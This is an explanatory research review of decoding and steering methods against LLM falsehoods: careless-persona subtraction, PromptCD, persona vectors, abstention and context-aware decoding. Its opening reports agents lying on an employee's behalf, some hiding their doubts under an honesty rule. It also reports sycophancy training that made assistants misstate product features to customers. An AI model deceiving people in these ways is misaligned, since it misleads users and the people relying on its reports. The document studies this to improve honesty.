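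An honesty instruction didn't help these agents either. Taraz and colleagues added a rule never to lie on the employee's behalf and ran five of the models with stronger confidentiality instructions. Of 100 agents, 28 made false claims with the rule and 30 without it. The number of false claims made without any acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the rule led some agents to leave out their doubts and still make the claim. Contrasting an honest prompt with a lying one would have the same weakness in this setting, because agents given the honest prompt would still make many of the false claims that the contrast was supposed to remove. Li and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing an agent's own honest and deceptive runs, provided that someone can tell the runs apart well enough to label them.

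## Subtracting a careless persona

In the simulated company chat, 21 agents made false claims without ever mentioning the contrary evidence in their reasoning. They may not have been lying, because people can also mislead by not caring what is true. The philosophy book *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005) compares the liar with the bullshitter. The liar must think he knows the truth, since he designs his falsehood to hide it. The bullshitter picks whatever statements suit his purpose, such as seeming patriotic in a speech, and doesn't care whether they are true, so some of them may be.

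The careless persona in the Canberra example was a weaker anti-expert than the liar because carelessness does not rule out the true answer. A careless persona often gives that answer, so subtracting the persona can penalise the truth as well as the error.

Subtraction should still help when carelessness makes the model favour one particular mistake. Simhi and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, which normally places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, placed it in the Pacific when they changed the prompt. Suppose a model gives the Indian Ocean a probability of 45% and the Pacific 50%, while its careless persona gives them 20% and 75%. Subtracting the persona at a strength of 1 raises the Indian Ocean's probability to 73%. If the persona instead spreads its errors, giving the Indian Ocean 40%, the Pacific 45% and other answers the rest, subtraction raises the Indian Ocean's probability to only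 47%. These invented numbers illustrate the condition that Lyu and colleagues derived, with the careless persona as the anti-expert.

Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from simple carelessness. He retells a story in which Fania Pascal, after an operation, told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, her fault was that she wasn't trying to be accurate, which is different from trying and making a mistake. Careless falsehoods include both kinds. A prompt can ask a model to be indifferent to accuracy, but it may not reproduce the mistakes the model makes while trying to be accurate, such as answering "pentagon" when told to be truthful.

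### Facts, wording and willingness to answer

A careless persona may change the facts a model states, how confidently it states them, and its willingness to answer. Asked about the Java Trench, the model might name the wrong ocean, name the right one and add "definitely" without checking, or guess where a careful speaker would decline. Subtracting the persona counteracts all three changes at once. The output can then look more careful because it has more hedges and refusals, even if it has no more correct answers.

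Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured indifference directly. They asked a model multiple-choice questions to find the probability $p$ that it gives to a statement, and recorded whether it claimed that the statement was true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. A sincere model has a correlation near 1 and a systematic liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims have little to do with its beliefs scores close to 1. For contrast, the sign of $r$ matters too, since a correlation near −1 is what makes a liar a good anti-expert.

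Liang and colleagues measured the index for models acting as assistants in a simulated shop, before and after training that rewarded the models for satisfying users. The training raised the index by 0.285. In a separate test, they varied whether the assistant's private information listed the cheapest product as having the feature a customer wanted, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the feature out. The trained model usually said that the product had the feature. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost the ability to identify it.

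Liang and colleagues did not run this subtraction, but their figures for Llama-3-8B allow a rough calculation of the effect of subtracting an indifferent model. The last column shows the result of treating each model's average shares of "yes", "unknown" and "no" claims as its probabilities for a single choice, then subtracting the trained model from the original at a strength of 1.

| Assistant's information | Correct claims, original model | Correct claims, trained model | Correct claims, calculated after subtraction |
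|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 47% |
| No information | 62.3% | 9.7% | 88% |
| Product lacks the feature | 61.9% | 25.8% | 57% |

Subtraction almost eliminates the tempting mistake of claiming a feature the product lacks, which falls from 11.8% to under 1%. But when the product does have the feature, subtraction also suppresses the true claim, and the model says it doesn't know in 46% of cases. If the other two situations are equally common, subtraction increases the number of correct claims only when fewer than about one product in five has the feature. A careless anti-expert is therefore most useful against a claim that is tempting and nearly always false, such as a popular misconception.

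### How strongly a prompt can change a model

A model prompted to play a careless persona may hardly be careless. When Simhi and colleagues cast a model as a student who only needed to pass, it made barely more mistakes on questions it knew the answers to than when they told it to be accurate. They scored only factual accuracy. Their prompt also told the student that guessing was better than leaving a blank, so it encouraged willingness to answer as well as low effort.

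Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, found the same weakness in other personas. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. They strengthen a persona by contrasting its system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant":

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

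The parameter $\alpha$ is the system prompt strength. At $\alpha=0$, the model responds to its prompt as usual. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of school maths problems when told to play a student who struggles with maths, nearly as many as when told to play a strong student (92.5%). At $\alpha=2$, it solved 11% as the weak student. Models differ a great deal in how they respond to the prompt alone, which was enough to reduce Olmo-3.1-32B's score to 19%.

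It might seem that one could amplify a careless persona in this way and then subtract it. But this is the same as subtracting the original persona more strongly. If $z$ are the ordinary logits and $z^c$ those of the careless persona, subtracting the amplified persona at a strength of $\beta$ gives

$$z + \beta\big(z - [z^c + \alpha(z^c - z)]\big) = z + \beta(1+\alpha)(z - z^c)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, this is ordinary subtraction at a strength of 3, and it has the usual side effects of greater strength.

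Amplifying the strong student persona at $\alpha=1$ raised maths accuracy by 1.5 points on one model and lowered it by 1 to 8 points on the other four. This is some evidence on whether contrast can make a model more accurate, but it doesn't directly test subtracting carelessness, because Dong and colleagues contrasted the strong student with the ordinary assistant and not with the weak student. Still, it was much easier to make the models worse at maths than better.

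Contrast more readily changed whether models would answer. Dong and colleagues told models to act as specialists, such as a medical assistant, and to refuse questions outside their field. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 18% of off-topic questions. At $\alpha=2$ it refused 81%, but the share of relevant questions it accepted fell from 99% to 44%. They then replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. At $\alpha=3$, this version refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of relevant ones. Using an anti-expert that shows the specific fault therefore led to far fewer refusals of relevant questions, although it hardly helped with off-topic questions written to trick the model.

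Dong and colleagues did not test honesty. They measured correct answers, refusals and reading level, but not how confidently the models expressed themselves.

### PromptCD and its honesty results

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, apply the same idea to honesty. They run one model under a positive prompt that encourages a behaviour and a negative prompt that discourages it or invites its opposite. This definition allows the negative persona to be either careless or a liar. Each token's score is

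$$\log P^{+} - \gamma \log P^{-}$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities under the two prompts and $\gamma$ is 0.5. This is half of $2\log P^+ - \log P^-$, so it ranks tokens exactly as the DExperts rule does at a strength of 1, with the positive prompt in place of the base model. A plausibility constraint removes tokens that the positive prompt makes unlikely. The software adds each chosen token to both texts, so the two sets of probabilities always refer to the same reply.

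Bi and colleagues measured honesty with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and with FActScore, the biography test. The scores before and after PromptCD were:

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | Correct statements in biographies | Statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 33.7 → 42.6 | 33.2% → 36.6% | 25.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.0 → 49.2 | 34.2% → 44.5% | 20.8 → 63.4 |
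| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.6 → 50.8 | 44.5% → 47.3% | 22.5 → 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.9 → 55.0 | 29.6% → 34.3% | 26.9 → 29.0 |

Both tests concern the factual claims a model generates or favors. Neither shows whether the model had learned the correct information when it made an error, so the gains could come from fewer careless errors, fewer misconceptions or a better choice of facts to mention. The tests also don't measure how confident the wording is.

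The last column suggests that PromptCD changed how much the models said. Multiplying the averages for Llama-3 gives about 7 correct and 14 false statements per biography without PromptCD, and about 28 correct and 35 false ones with it. The share of correct statements rose, but the number of false ones more than doubled. The same calculation gives more false statements for the other three models too, though the increase for Qwen2.5 is negligible. One would expect the opposite from removing a persona that talks too freely.

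It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from subtraction. Bi and colleagues compared PromptCD with several other methods on the honesty tests, but not with the positive prompt alone. They did test prompts alone on a different task, in which a model had to follow a passage that contradicted its knowledge. Llama-2 followed the passage in 43% of cases without help, 75% with the better of two prompts and 76% with PromptCD. The prompt therefore produced nearly all of the rise, though adding the contrast reduced answers from memory from 15% to 6%.

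The honesty tests could well follow the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted a model prompted to lie from a chat model, without adding a positive prompt, MC1 hardly changed. Their setup differed in other ways, so the missing comparison would be worth running.

PromptCD had a larger effect on harmful content than on honesty. On Llama-2, it raised the share of safe replies to adversarial prompts from 41% to 97%. A model can reply safely to such prompts just by refusing.

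Without the plausibility constraint, contrasting prompts can badly damage a model's answers. In Bi and colleagues' test with contradictory passages, Llama-2's output contained either the answer in the passage or the one from memory 78% of the time with the constraint and 31% without it. PromptCD also takes 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, because the model processes both prompts.

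### The hallucination persona vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. One such trait is hallucination, the tendency to make up information. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), the procedure builds a vector from five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions chosen to bring out the trait. In each pair, one prompt induces the trait and the other suppresses it. A language model then scores new replies for the trait and for coherence.

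Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted the hallucination vector from three models during text generation. At the highest strength, the hallucination score fell below 6% on every model. Coherence stayed above 89% on the two Qwen models but fell to 40% on Llama-3.1-8B. Much of Llama's text no longer made sense, so its low hallucination score is weak evidence that the method worked on that model.

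Izawa and colleagues also found that strong suppression damages coherence, and that the damage doesn't always show up on standard tests. On MMLU, the 57-subject exam, steering lowered the models' scores by at most 0.5% for every trait they tried except hallucination. This suggests the hallucination vector interferes with knowledge more than the vectors for traits such as humour. They reduced the loss of coherence by steering only three attention heads instead of a whole layer's activations.

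The vector also affects refusals. Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering, which adds the vector while a model trains on examples of the trait and removes it afterwards. The aim is for training to build less of the trait into the weights. It worked poorly against hallucination, and the trait score remained at 70% or more on every model. But the success rate of prompts designed to extract harmful content fell from 61% to 22% on Llama, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% on the two Qwen models.

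This side effect was welcome, but the vector may partly have been counteracting the training on hallucination examples, which had apparently made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests. Results were weaker on a different set of unsafe prompts, where the Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43%. Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusals when they subtracted the vector while the models were writing. Refusing a harmful request is also different from admitting ignorance, so their results don't show how often the steered models would say "I don't know".

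A model can stop making things up by recalling the right fact or by declining to answer, and either could lower the trait score. We therefore can't tell from the persona vector results whether steering corrected any careless errors.

### Testing carelessness separately

None of these studies isolates careless falsehoods. *HACK* (2025) comes closest, because it sorts wrong answers by whether the model knew the right one. Steering reduced errors on known questions but not errors caused by ignorance, as one would expect if steering helps a model use what it knows. But errors on known questions aren't all careless, since in Simhi and colleagues' work they include wrong answers that continue a pattern of mistakes in the prompt.

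Steering in *HACK* also changed as many as 7% of correct answers to wrong ones. This is a serious drawback because careless errors are fairly rare. If a model gets 10 out of 100 questions wrong despite knowing the answers, losing 7% of the other 90 adds about six errors, so steering would have to fix more than six of the original ten to be worthwhile. If the model gets only five wrong, even fixing all five would not make up for the new errors.

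A direct test would use questions that the model reliably answers correctly, with no incentive to mislead and no wrong examples in the prompt. It would compare subtracting a careless persona with using the careful prompt alone, and count wrong answers, hedges and refusals separately.

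## Gaps in knowledge that subtraction cannot fill

A model that lacks a fact can state it only by luck, however careful its persona. Simhi and colleagues tested how much a careful prompt helps. For each of their four altered prompts, they took 500 questions that a model had answered wrongly despite knowing the answer and 500 that it had answered wrongly through ignorance. They then added an instruction to answer factually and precisely despite any problems in the text. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right, as a range across three models and two trivia datasets.

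| Prompt behind the error | Corrected when the model knew the answer | Corrected when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 16.6–34.2% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 21.4–35.2% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 16.6–28.0% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 9.0–51.0% | 1.2–2.8% |

Part of this difference comes from how Simhi and colleagues chose the questions. The model had already got each unknown question wrong six times, so a right answer on the next try was unlikely. They attribute the few corrections to questions that they had wrongly classified as unknown. The model had answered each known question correctly six times, so almost any change to the prompt that produced the error might have brought the right answer back. The first row supports this suspicion, because its prompt already told the model to be accurate and repeating the instruction still corrected 17% to 34% of the errors. They ran no control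 that added an irrelevant sentence instead. They also tried the instruction only on wrong answers, so the results don't show how many right answers it would have changed to wrong ones.

The percentages also don't show how often small models lack the knowledge to answer. If the same percentages held for all of Llama's errors under the persona prompt, the instruction would have corrected about 207 wrong answers on TriviaQA questions within the model's knowledge and 118 on questions outside it. On Natural Questions, it would have corrected about 216 and 236. These corrections amount to about 4% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA and 3% on Natural Questions.

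This tested prompting rather than contrast, although *HACK* found the same split for steering. Because of the limit on information, recombining logits also can't create a fact they don't contain. But a model may contain facts that never appear in its output, and contrast might at least make it say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries.

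They trace such guesses to pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those it has read. But people who write about a birthday usually state a date, so a model that imitates them well also states dates, even for people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text.

Any model that generates statements can also classify them, by counting a statement as true if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. If nothing in the data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must make many errors, so the model must generate false birthdays.

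Rare facts determine how often this happens. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived the original bound using an idea from Alan Turing, which implies that if 20% of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, about 20% of further examples will concern people who are not in the sample. *Innovation* (2026) restates their result that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's rate of false statements roughly equals the probability of the facts missing from its training text.

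Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a response is false, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, and standard pretraining pushes it towards zero. It is zero if the responses that the model rates above a threshold probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text.

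Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, all correct, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. Then sr is 0.20, and $m$ is 364. For a calibrated model,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18$$

At least 18% of the model's responses are false. An upper bound shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the 18% estimate is close. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the lower bound drops to 8%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero and no longer rules out any error rate.

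Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that false answers are inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. It isn't calibrated in this sense, because "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in its training text. Later training could teach a language model to decline too, but the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so on average it scores better than declining. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gives any credit for "I don't know".

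They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so guessing a birthday loses almost 9 points on average.

Subtraction cannot supply a date that the model doesn't know. An anti-expert that ruled out one wrong date would improve the odds of guessing correctly only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364. Contrast might still change the model's habit of guessing, because that is a matter of behaviour.

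### Facts that a model holds but rarely states

Six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, collected 1,000 answers to each question, and compared ways of ranking the answers. Some rankings used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true when asked. Another used a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is correct.

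Knowledge of a fact was measured by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one ranked higher. On average, the classifier scored 40% higher than the best ranking based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand. In 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, though the model had never produced it. In a related example, Gemma was asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine also called the B58. It never produced the full reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked that first.

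The classifier's training rules out the explanation that it merely learned which answers the model finds likely. It was trained on right answers that were the model's own first choices and wrong answers that were randomly sampled at a high temperature. If it had learned only likelihood, it would have given a very low rank to an answer the model never gives. Still, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and whether a model that can only recognise an answer "knows" it depends partly on how "knows" is defined.

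Subtracting logits is unlikely to recover these facts. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples will usually fail the plausibility constraint, and the information that favours it is in the activations. Steering might recover some of them, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't test this. They used the classifier to choose the best of the 1,000 answers, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among them, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

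In larger models, a greater share of errors comes from failing to retrieve stored facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They count it as known if the model also answers four questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. A model might name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

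GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models of 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

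Ignorance accounted for more than nine-tenths of the small Llama model's errors in Simhi and colleagues' test, but that proportion clearly can't be generalized to the strongest models. The definitions do exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, since a Wikipedia passage gives a model plenty of help and the knowledge test requires success on all four questions. Wikipedia also covers fairly prominent facts. Even so, there is probably more for contrast to recover in a strong model than in a small one.

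Calderon and colleagues tested letting the model reason before it answered, but they didn't test contrast. In models designed to reason this way, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning adds text that may help the model find the answer, whereas subtraction at the answer only re-ranks the candidates already there.

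### Getting a model to say "I don't know"

When a model lacks the answer, "I don't know" is an honest reply, though it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrastive methods produce this reply. Models were given questions, each paired with a passage. They could answer half of the questions from memory, and half of the passages contained the answer. In a quarter of cases, the answer was in neither the model's memory nor the passage, so the model should have declined to answer.

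The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions. The abstention score, from 0 to 100, rises when the model declines unanswerable questions and falls when it declines the others. A perfect model would answer 75% of all questions correctly.

| Method | Right answers | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage only | 50.0% | 2.2 |
| Subtracting the model's scores without the passage | 48.3% | 2.1 |
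| Adjustable mix of scores with and without the passage | 62.4% | 0.9 |
| Prompt with an instruction to abstain | 38.4% | 52.1 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 52.3% | 55.5 |

Contrast without an explicit way to abstain almost never made the model decline. Kim and colleagues therefore add a third set of scores:

$$z = w_p\, z_p + w_c\, z_c + (1 - w_p - w_c)\, z_a$$

The logits $z_p$ come from the question alone, $z_c$ from the question with the passage, and $z_a$ from a prompt that also tells the model to abstain when it lacks the answer. The weights depend on how much each source reduces the model's uncertainty compared with a blank placeholder. If the question alone reduces it by 75% and the passage doesn't reduce it, memory gets a weight of 0.75 and the abstaining prompt gets 0.25. If each source reduces it by only 10%, they get 0.05 each and the abstaining prompt gets 0.90. (The published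 formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the accompanying description.)

The abstaining prompt alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement in abstention. Judging by the scores, both the prompt and the full method declined only about 45% of the unanswerable questions. The full method did better mainly because it wrongly declined fewer answerable questions, about 4% of all questions compared with more than 7% for the prompt. It also scored higher for abstention than a model fine-tuned to say "unknown", which scored 43.9. But with Llama-2-7B on another collection, HotpotQA, the prompt scored higher for abstention (48.7) than the full method (42.4).

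Kim and colleagues call this contrastive decoding, but it is a weighted average of three sets of scores. The "I don't know" comes from prompting the model for it, which works like adding an expert. Their results give little reason to expect that subtracting an anti-expert would produce the same reply.

To decline the right questions, a model must also be able to tell its correct answers from its mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models are poor at this even when they are well calibrated. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

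A better measure is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random scores give 0.5, and published methods typically reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 75 out of 100 questions right and whose confidence scores 0.71 on this measure. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 39 of its 75 right answers. At 0.85 it would still withhold about 21. The loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. Subtracting a persona that never declines would involve the same trade-off, unless the persona behaves differently on questions that the model can't answer.

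Yona and colleagues also cite a study by Joglekar and colleagues in which training taught models to confess deliberate violations but didn't help them confess hallucinations. That makes sense, since a model that guesses may have no true answer to compare its guess with. Reasoning doesn't solve this problem either. It helps models recall facts, but Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it made models hallucinate more or decline to answer less often.

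One proposal is for models to express their uncertainty instead of choosing between a confident answer and none. A model would say it is unsure whenever it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Users would get the right answers that a cautious model withholds, and the wrong ones would at least carry a warning. This wouldn't catch errors that the model makes consistently. The hedges must also vary with the model's uncertainty, so a contrast that made every answer sound more tentative wouldn't help.

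Some evidence suggests that a model's willingness to admit ignorance depends on more than its ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The score combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids unqualified false answers, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.81, although they were almost perfect at finding information that was in a document.

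Such a wide spread suggests that training strongly influences whether a model admits ignorance. Admitting ignorance is therefore a more realistic target for contrast than the missing facts. However, these questions may be easier to recognise as unanswerable than questions about ordinary gaps in knowledge, since an invented name or a very recent date can be a clue.

### Supplying the missing fact

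Filling a gap takes new information, and more training is one source. The smallest Gemma 3 model that Calderon and colleagues tested had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest only 23%. Yona and colleagues argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy came from storing more facts, and that models have improved less at recognising gaps in their knowledge. Adding facts by fine-tuning is riskier. For example, training on true biographies made a chat model write about people it had no information about. Kalai and colleagues cite another study in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them.

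The other source is retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and places it in the prompt. Models don't always use this text. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the original LLaMA a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". Their method, context-aware decoding, applies the DExperts rule without a separate expert and uses the same model without the passage as the anti-expert.

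In an invented example, the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.90 and "Three" 0.05 without the passage, and 0.55 and 0.40 with it. Other answers share the remaining 0.05 in both cases. Subtraction at a strength of 1 then raises "Three" from 0.40 to 0.89. The passage supplies the fact, and the subtraction makes the model rely on the passage more than on its memory.

On questions with a supporting document, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%. It had a larger effect when the document was altered to replace the right answer with a random name, which the model then gave 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. This helps when the document corrects outdated knowledge, but it also makes the model repeat more of the document's errors when the document is wrong.

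Context-aware decoding can also make correct answers wrong. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon without a passage, and the passage they supplied also named him. Yet three contrastive methods, including context-aware decoding, changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. When a model already favours the right answer without the passage, subtracting the scores it gives without the passage penalises that answer.

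Tao and Agrawal avoid this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passage before each token. If the two are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the software ignores the passage. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the passage, the software uses the predictions made with it unchanged. It uses contrast only when neither condition holds, which was rare, and most of the benefit came from choosing the right source.

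Retrieval also depends on searching at the right times. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's own uncertainty should determine when it searches, and they cite evidence that current search agents use their tools far more than they need to. An agent that searches too little will leave undetected gaps unfilled. Searching every time avoids that, but it takes more time and exposes the model to more of the unhelpful passages that can displace a right answer.
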